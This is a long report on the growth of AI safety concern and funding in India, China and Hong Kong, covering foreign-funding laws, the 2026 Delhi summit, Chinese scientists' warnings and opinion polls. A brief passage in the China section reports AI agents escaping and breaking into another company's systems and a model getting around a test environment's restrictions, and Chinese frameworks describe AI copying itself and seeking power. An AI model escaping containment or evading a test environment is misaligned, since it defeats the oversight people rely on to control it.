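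The ministry has cancelled 22,498 registrations under the law over the past decade, and Human Rights Watch and its co-signatories say many of the organisations lost theirs because of their human rights work. They name Oxfam India and the Centre for Policy Research, a Delhi think tank, among those the authorities have targeted. They think the new list of activities effectively excludes policy research and advocacy, and that vague words such as "political" leave officials too much discretion. In 2020 India's Supreme Court interpreted "political nature" to mean only active party politics, and the critics fear the new list undermines that judgment.

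The government has also justified its restrictions as a defence against the financing of terrorism. But the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards on this, rated India only partially compliant with its recommendation on non-profits in 2024. As ICNL explains, the task force objected that India restricts every foreign-funded organisation instead of only those at risk.

For AI safety, the dispute matters most to groups that work on policy. Officials have little reason to object to a course for engineers, but a think tank that wants India to regulate the most capable AI models would need the government's permission to take foreign money for work meant to persuade that same government. The critics' examples don't include any AI organisations, so it's hard to say how officials would treat one.

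### Individuals, companies and charities abroad

The Act covers individuals, trusts and companies as well as non-profits, so taking the money as an individual does not automatically avoid its restrictions. Some people, including judges, civil servants, legislators and the editors of news publications, cannot accept foreign contributions at all. The rules are looser for gifts between relatives. Since 2022 the limit on contributions from relatives abroad has been 1 million rupees a year, ten times the earlier limit.

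Ordinary payment for work is generally different from a donation. A laboratory in California can hire a programmer in Hyderabad or buy software testing from an Indian company because it gets something in return. But a foundation that only wanted a local group to exist would be taking a risk if it presented its grant as a contract.

A foreign charity can also spend the money itself. Because of India's rules on international payments, the organisers of EAGxIndia 2026 had a travel agent book subsidised journeys within the country, while they directly reimbursed people who came from abroad. Online courses are simpler still, because no money enters India when a student in Chennai takes a free course from BlueDot. Fellowships abroad also avoid the restrictions, but they take people away from the local community.

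Donors who use these routes can train individuals in India fairly easily, but building an Indian organisation is much harder. Money from Indian donors is not a foreign contribution, so it may be the best long-term solution for groups that want an office and permanent staff.

### Safety on the agenda in Delhi

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. The first summit in the series, at Bletchley Park in 2023, had concentrated on the dangers of advanced AI, but India wanted its summit to reflect the interests of poorer countries. Before the summit opened, Abhishek Singh, one of the main organisers, described three goals to the newsletter Transformer: to use AI to empower people and promote innovation, to present India as a supplier of AI services to the world, and to widen access to computing power, data and algorithms.

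Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much* (2026) describes seven working groups, which the organisers called "chakras", including one on safe and trusted AI. Singh said the safety of the most advanced models was still "on the table", but that the conversation had moved on since Bletchley Park and "the worst has not come true". Nicolas Miailhe, who co-founded the dialogue group AI Safety Connect, worried that seven themes would dilute the original purpose.

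Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, chaired the safety working group with co-chairs from Brazil and Japan. Four months later, in a conversation with Nidhi Singh of the think tank Carnegie India, he rejected the idea that India had sidelined safety and estimated that more than 60% of the events had dealt with "access, safety, cross-border collaboration, and related matters". *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran, 2026) also discusses two results of the working group: a guidance note on AI governance that 22 countries endorsed, and the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tests and tools that still lacks a proper budget.

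The 60% is less informative than it sounds, because it includes "access", which would cover a session on giving African universities cheaper computing power, and Ravindran gives no separate figure for safety. He also uses "safety" broadly, to include job losses and whether people trust AI. The risk he would most like others to notice is emotional dependence on chatbots.

He said that in countries where AI could improve basic health care and education, it would be wrong to begin by warning of "a 0.0001 percent existential risk". He probably meant the number as a figure of speech rather than an estimate. Still, someone who thought the real chance was 10% would be unlikely to choose it, so the remark is some evidence of his own level of concern as well as of his diplomacy. He also named "existential risk" as one of the two most overused terms in AI safety. Yet he took the new ability of AI systems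 to find and exploit software vulnerabilities seriously, and said India had to act very quickly.

Two members of India's AI safety community who attended the summit thought much less of it than Ravindran did. In the policy and education sessions they chose, panellists spoke in generalities and nobody discussed how people might gradually lose power to AI. They saw only a small part of a programme with hundreds of sessions and admitted that policy was new to them, while Ravindran was defending his own working group. Both accounts can be accurate, since diplomats can negotiate a guidance note on safety while most of the public sessions are about other topics.

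The two attendees noticed that some panellists spoke far more frankly about serious risks in private than on stage. Counting sessions or reading the official texts would therefore underestimate how many participants were concerned. But the panellists may also have told two worried listeners what they wanted to hear.

### What happened at the side events

About 250 people attended AI Safety Connect's own two-day event at a Delhi hotel during the summit. It had a narrower theme and better-known AI safety researchers, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley. The same two attendees found it much more substantial. It included numerical models of how criminals might use AI in cyberattacks and a technical discussion of how to keep AI systems under control. But they found a workshop on "red lines" that AI should never cross disappointing. Almost everyone agreed on prohibitions such as not letting AI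 kill people, and nobody explained how to enforce them.

AI Safety Asia, a non-profit founded in 2024, wanted to reach ministers. It sought $60,000 for a 55-minute session on "AI crisis diplomacy" at the summit, two or three follow-up calls to governments and a private memo. Half was for staff and contractors. With about $100,000, it would also have helped to run a reception for the new edition of the International AI Safety Report at the Canadian High Commission, which was providing the venue. It is unclear how much AI Safety Asia raised.

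AI Safety Asia's appeal is a good example of concern about AI with little emphasis on extinction risk. The group planned a keynote by Russell, who has warned about loss of control for years, and listed a Singaporean official among the confirmed speakers. But the crises it described were deepfake fraud, cyberattacks and damage to critical infrastructure, which are familiar problems for interior ministers. A donor worried about extinction could still support the session, believing that governments that learn to cooperate on fraud will be better prepared for worse crises.

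The least expensive event was an informal meeting on 17 February, which volunteers paid for. Around 80 people registered and 30 to 40 came, with another 15 to 20 on a waiting list because the room was too small. They discussed how AI might cause a catastrophe, when it might happen and whether to pause development. A chat group for people interested in AI safety at the summit grew to about 180 members. Many members had not known of each other before, which suggests that concern in India extended beyond the membership of any one group.

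### Law, size or the funders' priorities

The law cannot be the main reason so little money arrived before 2026, because Open Philanthropy made much larger grants for cleaner air in India under the same Act. Its *South Asian Air Quality* lists $194,920 for Janaagraha, an Indian non-profit, almost the same amount as in the example above. Open Philanthropy's *Council on Energy, Environment, and Water* lists two grants totalling $900,000 to a research organisation in Delhi. Longterm Wiki's *Air Pollution Action Group* records another $1.3 million in September 2025 for a group that works with government agencies.

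These grants add up to about $2.4 million, more than 300 times what the course in Hyderabad received. The dated grants all came after the 2020 amendments. Even organisations that work closely with officials can evidently accept foreign money, as long as the government welcomes their subject.

However, the recipients were established bodies with their own research or projects, and India has few of those in AI safety. A new volunteer group cannot register for three years, and no larger charity can forward a foreign grant to it. The group can apply for prior permission, but the paperwork is hard to justify for a grant as small as the $6,710 Raj wanted. The Act therefore hinders small first grants the most, and such grants have started many AI safety groups in other countries.

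The size of the local movement alone is a poor explanation for where grants went. The hub in Singapore received its grants with hardly any visible local movement behind it, while EA India has hundreds of members and a conference. EA India's organisers put more of the blame on communication. In *What 300 conversations taught us about community building*, they write that funders need to see promising people doing work that clearly matters, and that Indian groups have to make extra effort to explain their context. They regret not having documented their own decisions better. They add that many young Indians expect to support their parents or younger siblings, which makes it hard to work unpaid for a year or two while waiting for a grant.

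Until 2026, the funders' priorities seem to have mattered most. Nobody offered Raj any money, so the home ministry never had to decide whether to block it. The law may have deterred a donor, but nothing on the platform suggests that it did. The large sums went to Impact Academy, which looked for talented individuals and connected them with organisations abroad. That is a reasonable choice for a funder who wants the best research as soon as possible, but it leaves India with more trained people than places for them to work.

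The balance may change under the new rules. A funder wanting to support an Indian think tank's work on AI policy would have to find a listed activity that fits, and accept that the ministry will know the original donor's identity and that an official may consider the work political. Groups that teach or do technical research should have an easier time.

### Who talked about extinction

The clearest public calls for a halt came from outside the official programme. One protester outside the summit demanded a pause in developing superintelligence. Another person there also wanted a pause, but mainly because of concentrated power and state surveillance. There is no evidence that anyone paid either of them to call for one. The volunteers at the informal meeting, who paid their own expenses, also debated a pause.

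Foreign influence may still have shaped these people's views. Raj's list of courses shows how someone in a provincial Indian city can learn about AI risk almost entirely from Western-funded programmes, and he is unlikely to be the only one. Finding out how many people at the meeting had worried about AI before taking such a course would require interviews.

The best-placed Indian experts did not need effective-altruist money to take part in the debate. Ravindran leads several research centres at his institute, helped to write India's AI governance guidelines and joined a United Nations scientific panel on AI after the summit. He often talks about AI safety but is reluctant to talk about extinction. If an equally prominent Indian scientist had campaigned about extinction risk without effective-altruist funding, that would be strong evidence that the concern arose locally, but no such scientist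 emerged at the summit. Opinion polls may show more worry among the general public than among the summit's panellists.

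## China and Hong Kong: scientists' warnings and the part played by foreign money

Several of China's most respected computer scientists have warned that AI could escape human control or wipe people out. They work at public universities and state-backed laboratories. The public grant lists, which are incomplete, show no longtermist money for any of them. But they read Western books on the subject and met the people who wrote them, sometimes at events that longtermist donors helped fund.

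### Warnings before ChatGPT

In 2015, the year Open Philanthropy began making AI grants, Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University, wrote about a "superbrain", a machine that could surpass the human brain and keep improving itself. He saw no fundamental obstacle to building one. He was mostly hopeful, but admitted that "whether we'll encounter angels or devils remains to be seen", according to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on three Chinese researchers.

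By 2021 he was less optimistic, and he and six colleagues published a paper on the risks of artificial general intelligence and how to counter them. One co-author was Gao Wen, a dean at Peking University who had led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership. The team argued that a system able to improve itself could set off an "intelligence explosion", and that without enough countermeasures the result would "inevitably be catastrophic". Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, treats the paper as an early sign that some of the country's most influential scientists were thinking about catastrophe.

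The paper isn't impressive as research, though that matters little for dating the concern it expresses. It recommends evolutionary algorithms as a way to give machines human values, then calls the same method extremely difficult in the next paragraph.

Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing spent 30 years at American universities and won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, before returning to China in 2004. Around 2020 he began to mention AI safety in public talks. Zhang Hongjiang, who chaired a state-backed laboratory called the Beijing Academy of AI, discussed the safety of very capable AI with Stuart Russell of Berkeley at a Chinese conference in 2021. This shows he took the subject seriously, but it is hard to tell from a conversation with a guest how likely he thought a disaster was.

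Zhang Bo, who helped to found AI research at Tsinghua in 1978, said in a 2022 speech that researchers had expected to lose control of robots only once the machines were nearly as intelligent as people. But "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary", he said. He meant neural networks whose behaviour nobody could fully explain, and he worried most about biased algorithms and deepfake fraud. He is also chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products, which gives him a reason to stress the danger.

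*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces concern about catastrophe among Chinese technical experts to at least the late 2010s. Huang's article is older, but most of the warnings with known dates come from 2020 or later.

### Signatures and speeches from 2023

After ChatGPT appeared, more scientists spoke up, and more bluntly. Huang signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on models larger than GPT-4. TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) reported that Xianyuan Zhan of Tsinghua, Ya-Qin Zhang and Yi Zeng signed the Statement on AI Risk when it came out that May. The Center for AI Safety's list of signatories also includes Jianyi Zhang of the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute.

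TechNode did not count Huang, Yao or Zhang Hongjiang among the signatories. But in October 2023 Yao, Hinton, Bengio and others warned in a paper of the "marginalization or extinction of humanity", so a missing signature is poor evidence of what a scientist believed.

| Scientist | Workplace | First dated sign of interest | What he feared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang Tiejun | Peking University, Beijing Academy of AI | 2015 | Machines that learn almost everything and run far faster than people |
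| Andrew Yao | Tsinghua University | About 2020 | A "new species" that eliminates humanity |
| Zhang Hongjiang | Beijing Academy of AI | 2021 | Loss of control, judging by a book he endorsed |
| Ya-Qin Zhang | Tsinghua University | 2023 | A technology as dangerous as uranium |
| Yi Zeng | Chinese Academy of Sciences | 2023 | AI "replacing" humankind |

Each man had begun to worry by the date given, and possibly earlier. Zeng, for example, published on international cooperation in AI ethics in 2020 and may have been thinking about human extinction by then.

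Zeng warned the UN Security Council about AI in 2023. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes him on the "risk of AI replacing and causing the extinction of humankind", a risk he expected in both the short and the long term. MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, so it has an interest in finding allies in Beijing, but Zeng's words need little interpretation. Yao said at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".

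Scientists in China seldom contradict the party in public, and some may talk about superintelligence because it makes them look farsighted. The essay on the three researchers discusses both problems and notes that most of their remarks were in Chinese, often in speeches to entirely Chinese audiences, so they were unlikely to be meant to impress foreigners. Ambition is an especially weak explanation for Huang's 2015 article, because the party had no policy on the subject that he could have won favor by supporting.

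These scientists have not always acted on their concern. In 2024, Gao described artificial general intelligence as a distant possibility. Huang has since argued for strengthening defences against AI instead of weakening its capabilities. The Beijing Academy of AI has produced little safety research of its own, while the Shanghai AI Laboratory, under Zhou Bowen, has produced much more.

### From the scientists to the party

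Professors in China often sit on the committees that advise ministries, while company executives have less say in policy than their American counterparts. Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua, chaired one such committee at the science ministry. In September 2021 it issued ethical norms that included keeping AI "always under human control". President Xi Jinping used almost the same words in October 2023, when he introduced China's principles for governing AI internationally. Weeks later, at Bletchley Park, China signed the declaration on catastrophic risks.

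Similar words can mislead, however, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". Party leaders had also long asked for "controllable" AI, by which they seemed to mean AI controlled by the Chinese state. China had reason to sign the Bletchley Declaration whether or not its leaders feared AI, since its officials worry about being excluded from international rule-making.

The party went further in July 2024. Its Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for about five years, called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The clause comes shortly after others on food, drugs and biosecurity. Sheehan infers that the leaders had large threats to public safety in mind rather than politically sensitive chatbot answers, which they dealt with in a separate section. But the official explanation mentioned jobs and privacy, not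 the scientists' scenarios. A provincial official writing about the decision in the party's newspaper did ask for research on the "safety and controllability" of large models.

Two months later, a framework released under the guidance of the internet regulator removed some of the doubt. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes it as the first Chinese framework of its kind to include an explicit loss-of-control scenario. Its drafters could not rule out that a future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, seek power and compete with people for control, a scenario close to the one Huang and Gao described in 2021.

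The scientists probably helped bring this about, because they had access and had made the argument first. It is harder to say how much they mattered compared with the arrival of ChatGPT or the example of foreign governments.

### The safety association and its money

In June 2024 Max Tegmark spoke on a panel at the Beijing Academy of AI's conference, and several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea of a Chinese AI safety institute. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then seemed to compete for the role. The result was a coalition, the China AI Safety and Development Association. Its founders launched it in Paris in February 2025 and described it as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes.

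Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* lists eight founding members:

- **Universities and research institutes:** Tsinghua, Peking University and the Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences.
- **State-backed laboratories:** the Beijing Academy of AI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute.
- **Government-affiliated think tanks:** the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and the China Center for Information Industry Development.

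Yao, Xue and Zeng all hold leading roles in the association. Its founders called for "early warning thresholds" for systems that could pose catastrophic or existential risks in its founding document, so they were willing to use the extinction-risk framing in an official setting, at least abroad. The association's name puts safety before development in English but after it in Chinese.

The association mainly represents China in international discussions and does not test models itself, although some of its members do. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that the association had no dedicated staff or budget. Britain, by comparison, gave its institute £50 million a year and more than 100 staff. An official at China's main economic planning agency has confirmed that the government backs the association, but the association's exact place in the bureaucracy is unclear.

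The association has no budget, so it depends on its members, who depend mainly on the Chinese state for money. The scientists also depend mainly on the state, and they had secure posts before they said anything about extinction. A foreign donor could have paid for a workshop or a student somewhere in these institutions, but such a grant could hardly explain the views of a Turing Award winner who already ran his own institute.

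Singer and colleagues think the association's leading experts are sincerely worried, while the government probably supports it mostly to take part in global discussions. If so, the state may not share the worries of the scientists whose institution it paid for.

### Stronger language in 2025 and 2026

The official texts have become more explicit since then. The September 2025 version of the safety framework added the possibility of a sudden "leap" in machine intelligence. An expert commentary on the regulator's website explained that one of the framework's principles was meant to guard against threats to human survival. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026), a newspaper column, reports that the next version includes a warning that AI may show a self-accelerating trend.

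Xi repeated in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control". He was speaking in Shanghai, where China had just founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 28 other countries. *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (China Economic Review, 2026) also reports that he promised 5,000 AI training places, which are more relevant to countries that want to use AI than to people who want to restrain it.

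On 16 November 2026, an article in the party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, warned that in an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports Sheehan's judgement that no outlet of such authority had used stronger language on existential risk. Some readers took the article as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy, and it did not ask anyone to slow down. Days later, Donald Trump said after meeting Xi that the two countries would agree on "joint guardrails" for AI.

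By then officials had recent incidents to consider as well as scientists' arguments. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face's systems. In August, a Chinese model, Kimi K3, got around the restrictions of a British test environment.

In The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), the journalist Lily Kuo describes a widespread view in China that doomsday warnings are remote and Western, and a belief that the state could simply shut AI down. Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, recounts that when American AI leaders proposed a slowdown in September 2026, China's foreign ministry called it "fearmongering". Because the proposal came from a rival country's companies, the ministry may have been responding more to competition than to the risk itself. Chan (2026), in *How China became climate-pilled*, argues that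 Chinese policymakers need to see AI safety as a domestic priority rather than a foreign demand. If Chan is right, conspicuous American funding could harm the cause of AI safety in China.

### Books and lectures from abroad

Some of the Chinese scientists' ideas came from foreign books. Huang and Gao's 2021 paper summarises approaches to alignment from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and cites Tegmark's *Life 3.0*. Also in 2021, Huang and Zhang Hongjiang endorsed the Chinese translation of *Human Compatible*, in which Russell explains why people might lose control of machines that pursue fixed goals.

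Western donors helped fund both Bostrom's institute and work connected with Russell's centre, so they may have indirectly paid for some of the ideas that reached Chinese readers. But endorsing a book also suggests prior sympathy with it, and Huang had written about the superbrain six years earlier. Western authors probably gave him better arguments and a vocabulary for a question he already had.

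Less senior researchers may have been more open to persuasion. In the early 2020s Concordia AI, a small organisation in Beijing, ran what its staff called the first lecture series on AI alignment in China. The speakers included Tegmark, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and David Krueger, who initiated the Statement on AI Risk. Concordia also translated writing on alignment into Chinese to advertise the lectures. This work was the closest thing in mainland China to the field-building that funders pay for elsewhere.

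### Concordia AI

Concordia's founder, Brian Tse, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, a 2025 podcast interview, that he became interested in AI governance about ten years earlier. He was working in a start-up at Tsinghua when the program AlphaGo was beating the best players of the board game Go. That interest took him to Britain, where he became a policy affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), one of Open Philanthropy's main British grantees. He also advised OpenAI on how to release an early language model. By his own account, he was interested in AI governance before he encountered effective altruism's institutions, but he spent formative years among them.

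GovAI still lists Brian Tse as an affiliate and credits him with the Chinese version of OpenAI's charter (GovAI, *Brian Tse*). His colleague Kwan Yee Ng has a similar position at Oxford and helped to write the International AI Safety Report (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *Kwan Yee Ng*).

Concordia advises Chinese government bodies, takes part in committees that set technical standards, and helps companies write safety procedures. In 2025 it and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework for managing severe risks from advanced AI, along with test results for Chinese and foreign models. A Western charity would struggle to work this closely with regulators in Beijing.

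The sources of Concordia's income are not public. It calls itself an independent social enterprise, and GovAI refers to it by an older name, Concordia Consulting, so some of its income may come from fees. It does not appear in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's table of grants up to 2023. But a consulting contract with a Western foundation might leave no public record, and Concordia could also have Chinese clients or donors. Its staff have intellectual ties to longtermist institutions, but those ties don't establish who funds it.

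### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Foreign money is easier to trace for the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Yao, Bengio, Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first meeting at Ditchley Park, England, in October 2023, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). Further meetings followed in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names the Safe AI Forum as the organiser.

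The Forum began as a project of FAR.AI, which acted as its receiving charity. *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025) announced its independence in May 2025. Open Philanthropy gave the Forum $1.17 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended another $1.08 million. The Packard Foundation, which is outside effective altruism, lists a $450,000 grant for the dialogues in *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*. The two funders with ties to effective altruism supplied five-sixths of the $2.7 million in these grants.

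The money cannot have caused the Chinese founders' concern, since Yao had been raising the subject for about three years before the first meeting. It paid for them to meet foreign colleagues and agree on joint texts. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, they proposed red lines for developers. Peng Zhang, the head of the Chinese AI company Zhipu, signed that text, and two months later Zhipu became the first Chinese company to join an international set of safety commitments. Zhipu might have joined anyway, but the dialogue at least gave Zhang practice in agreeing to such commitments.

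There is also evidence that the meetings reached people who had not attended. Researchers at a national laboratory in Beijing wrote a commentary explaining China's 2024 safety framework, which appeared in a journal overseen by a government cybersecurity body. Concordia AI reports that they quoted Hinton's warnings and the statement from the Venice dialogue, a meeting that longtermist donors had helped to pay for.

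### China's law on foreign non-profits

Donors who wanted to fund a group in Beijing directly would face the Overseas NGO Law, in force since January 2017. It applies to foundations, think tanks and other non-profits from outside the mainland, including those from Hong Kong. The law concentrates on the foreign organisations that provide money, whereas India's mostly regulates the recipients.

A foreign non-profit has two legal ways to operate in mainland China. It can open a representative office, which requires an official Chinese sponsor and registration with the police. The sponsor must approve the office's plans and spending every year. Or it can carry out a temporary activity of up to one year through a Chinese partner, such as a university, which files the papers with the police. If it has done neither, people and organisations in the mainland may not accept its money for activities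 there. A foreign non-profit also may not raise funds in the mainland or pay for political activities, a term the law does not define.

If a Californian foundation wanted to give $10,000 a year to students who run an AI safety reading group in Beijing, the students could not accept the money directly. Their university would have to act as the partner, and an administrator would have to explain to the police why an American donor was paying students to discuss human extinction. The paperwork would expire when the activity ended. Few administrators would go to that trouble for $10,000.

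Other kinds of contact are easier. Separate rules govern exchanges between Chinese and foreign universities, and an ordinary commercial contract with a foreign company does not count as a grant from a non-profit. Students can read a translated book or take a course abroad without filing anything. The law therefore favours the kinds of influence least likely to appear in grant lists.

Besides this law and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's own exclusions, donors also have to consider American trade policy. In March 2025 the United States put the Beijing Academy of AI on a trade blacklist, which makes American partners more cautious.

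### A volunteer group in Hong Kong

Hong Kong has its own legal system, so a foreign foundation can support a local group there without going through the mainland's procedure. AI Safety Hong Kong, which describes itself as the city's first and only organisation for AI safety field-building, grew out of effective altruism. Kenneth Chan, the managing director of Effective Altruism Hong Kong, gathered the core team and runs its daily work. The team also includes a lawyer, a specialist in banking technology and an adviser on digital safety.

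The group started monthly webinars in April 2026, with about 50 people usually watching live. About 40 people register for each of its reading groups, and 20 to 25 attend. Everyone on the team had already encountered AI safety, for instance through BlueDot courses or fellowships. An adviser who had helped dozens of university and national groups spent more than 20 hours coaching them.

They had raised no money and covered the costs themselves. On Manifund they asked for at least $20,000, which would pay for another year of the current programme, including events, a shared workspace and basic incorporation. With $60,000 they would rent a room, translate materials into Chinese and apply for charitable status. With $85,000 they would add a conference for about 150 people in 2027, but the core team would still be unpaid.

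The group thinks that Hong Kong's public debate barely touches on catastrophic risk from AI, and that officials mostly discuss bias, privacy and transparency. Its account is plausible, although it needs donors to believe it. However, Tse said in his podcast interview that Hong Kong was among the five leading Chinese cities for research groups that had published several papers on AI safety.

The volunteers hope to influence the mainland, and some people already cross the border from Shenzhen for their events. To hold the same event in Shenzhen, the volunteers would need a local partner because they would be an overseas non-profit. They also worry about remaining a small, insular English-speaking group, a problem familiar to the groups in Tokyo.

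Hong Kong is almost the reverse of Beijing. The work there began with an effective altruist organiser, and the group has no backing from famous scientists or a state budget. Even in Hong Kong, grants did not start the work, but Western donors had subsidised some of the courses that prepared the volunteers for it.

### Home-grown or imported

Huang's early article, Yao's talks and Zhang Bo's quite different route to the problem of control suggest that senior Chinese scientists would have worried about AI without longtermist grants. None of the three needed a foreign donor to give them a job or a platform. The essay on the three researchers makes the simpler point that people everywhere feel anxious when a technology they can't control is transforming the world around them.

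Three details suggest that ideas about AI risk spread to China from abroad. The 2021 paper borrowed from Bostrom, Yao had spent most of his career in America, and the association's "early warning thresholds" resemble proposals from Western researchers. Singer and colleagues find that ideas developed within China joined an international movement, and that international ideas also took institutional form in China. Both can be true if the worry was partly local and the remedies came largely from abroad.

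China is therefore a good test of whether concern can grow without local grants, but not of whether it can grow without longtermist ideas. The influence of those ideas on Huang is uncertain in 2015 but visible in his citations by 2021. They may have been decisive for a student who first heard about alignment at one of Concordia's lectures.

The institutions differ in how much they depend on longtermist grants. Without these grants, the dialogues would lose most of their known funding, and the Chinese scientists would have fewer chances to draft texts with Bengio and Russell. Yao would still have his post at Tsinghua, and the association would keep the support of its members and the government.

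## Concern about extinction in polls, researcher surveys and open letters

Most of the people in the country cases had already joined a group, applied for a grant or spoken in public. Opinion polls also reach people who have never heard of effective altruism, and surveys of AI researchers reach scientists no funder has noticed. Open letters are less independent, because the organisers choose whom to contact first. The results of all three depend heavily on the wording, especially whether it concerns human extinction or jobs, privacy and everyday life.

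### Polls about extinction and loss of control

The clearest recent polls on extinction did not cover Asia. *Большинство жителей шести стран увидели в ИИ угрозу человечеству*, an article on the Azerbaijani news site Vesti.az, summarises a September 2026 Politico poll in Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the United States. In each country, between 55% and 65% of respondents thought the risk of AI destroying humanity was moderate, substantial or almost inevitable. On average, 12% chose "almost inevitable".

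In a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from late May and early June 2026, 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). A country could likewise have many worried citizens and hardly any AI safety groups.

The date of a poll may matter too. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic in early September 2026, when millions of people learned that leading AI researchers put the chance of a catastrophe at 10%, 20% or more. The American poll came before the panic and Politico's results came out afterwards, but the two polls' questions differ too much to tell whether the panic changed anyone's mind.

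Even identical wording gives very different results in different groups. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares three surveys that used the sentence from the 2023 Statement on AI Risk. About 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with it in 2023, as did about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Among 89 people at a public event on the subject at Harvard, 93% agreed before the event started. The Japanese researchers surveyed after the 2023 conference in Tokyo could easily have held their views before it, too.

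For Asia, the nearest substitutes for questions about extinction are questions about threats in general or about AI getting out of control. Ipsos asked 24,471 adults in 34 countries whether a rogue AI program was likely to cause problems around the world in 2023. According to the World Economic Forum (2023), an average of 27% said it was likely, with much higher figures in India, Indonesia and China. But respondents could have said yes with much smaller harms than extinction in mind, such as a program crashing a few stock exchanges.

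*Existential threats*, by the Elders, a group of former world leaders, reports an August 2024 poll of 10,659 people in India, Indonesia, Brazil, South Africa and the United States. In the poll, 60% saw AI as a significant threat, compared with 76% for climate change and 71% for pandemics. However, 81% were worried about job losses from automation and 80% feared cyberattacks that use AI, so many of those who saw a threat may not have been thinking of extinction. The Elders also write that 79% of Chinese respondents want a pause in AI development and that 56% of South Koreans see AI as a global priority, but these two figures deserve little weight because they come from other research that the Elders do not name.

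The British firm Public First ran a larger poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Japan, Singapore and India. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports that just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years. Loss of human control was one of the most common fears, and many respondents described scenarios in which AI "takes control". GZERO Media does not say how common this fear was in each country.

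Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports which concerns about AI people raise when nobody suggests extinction to them. In December 2025 the company's chatbot, Claude, interviewed 80,508 of its users in 159 countries. It asked whether AI could develop in ways that would go against what they wanted or valued, then sorted the answers by topic. Only 6.7% raised existential risk, a category that included uncontrollable AI as well as extinction, while 26.7% complained that AI was unreliable.

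Abstract worries, including existential risk, were less common in South and Southeast Asia than elsewhere. East Asians were unusually worried about people losing the ability to think for themselves (18%) or their sense of meaning (13%). The answers are useful evidence of what comes to mind first, but only among people who already liked Claude enough to use it. Anthropic does not offer Claude in mainland China, so the responses from roughly 10,000 East Asians provide little evidence of opinion there.

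### General worry

Far more polls ask how people feel about AI in general, and their headlines can seem to contradict each other. In September 2026, Diego-Rosell (2026) reported for the polling company Gallup, in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, that optimism outweighed concern across 37 countries, although worry was high in the West. Five days earlier, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) described another 37-country survey, in which the Pew Research Center found pessimism about AI's effect on jobs and inequality.

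In the Pew survey, 76% of South Koreans expected AI to destroy more jobs than it creates, and 54% expected it to widen the gap between rich and poor, more than in any other country. Yet South Korea was one of the few countries where more people were excited about AI than concerned, according to the Russian news agency APN's *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026).

Hankook Research's *2025년 인공지능 인식조사* (2025) asked 1,000 adults in South Korea in June 2025 how strongly they felt each of six emotions about recent progress in AI. It found that 79% felt anticipation and 60% felt fear, so at least 39% felt both. Pew instead asks people whether they are more concerned or more excited. New Space Economy reports that in Pew's 2025 survey, 61% of South Koreans said they felt both equally and only 16% were mainly concerned. The 16% is therefore a poor estimate of how many South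 Koreans are afraid of AI.

Worry about jobs in general also differs from worry about one's own job. The Star's *South-East Asians are very worried about AI* (2026) reports on a survey of more than 60,000 people in 61 countries about whether they feared AI could replace them at work. Most Australians were not worried, even though 76% told Pew that AI would destroy more jobs than it creates.

| Source | People surveyed | Question | Results in Asia |
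|---|---|---|---|
| New Space Economy, on Pew 2025 | Adults in 25 countries | More concerned or more excited? | Mainly concerned: South Korea 16%, India 19% |
| APN, on Pew 2026 | Adults in 37 countries | More concerned or more excited? | Mainly excited: South Korea 21%, Bangladesh 10%, with fewer concerned in both |
| The Star | More than 60,000 people in 61 countries | Could AI replace your own job? | Worried minus not worried: Philippines +61, Indonesia +36, Malaysia +9, Thailand +2, Japan −23 |
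| Hankook Research | 1,000 South Korean adults | How strongly do you feel each emotion? | Fear 60%, suspicion 63%, anticipation 79% |

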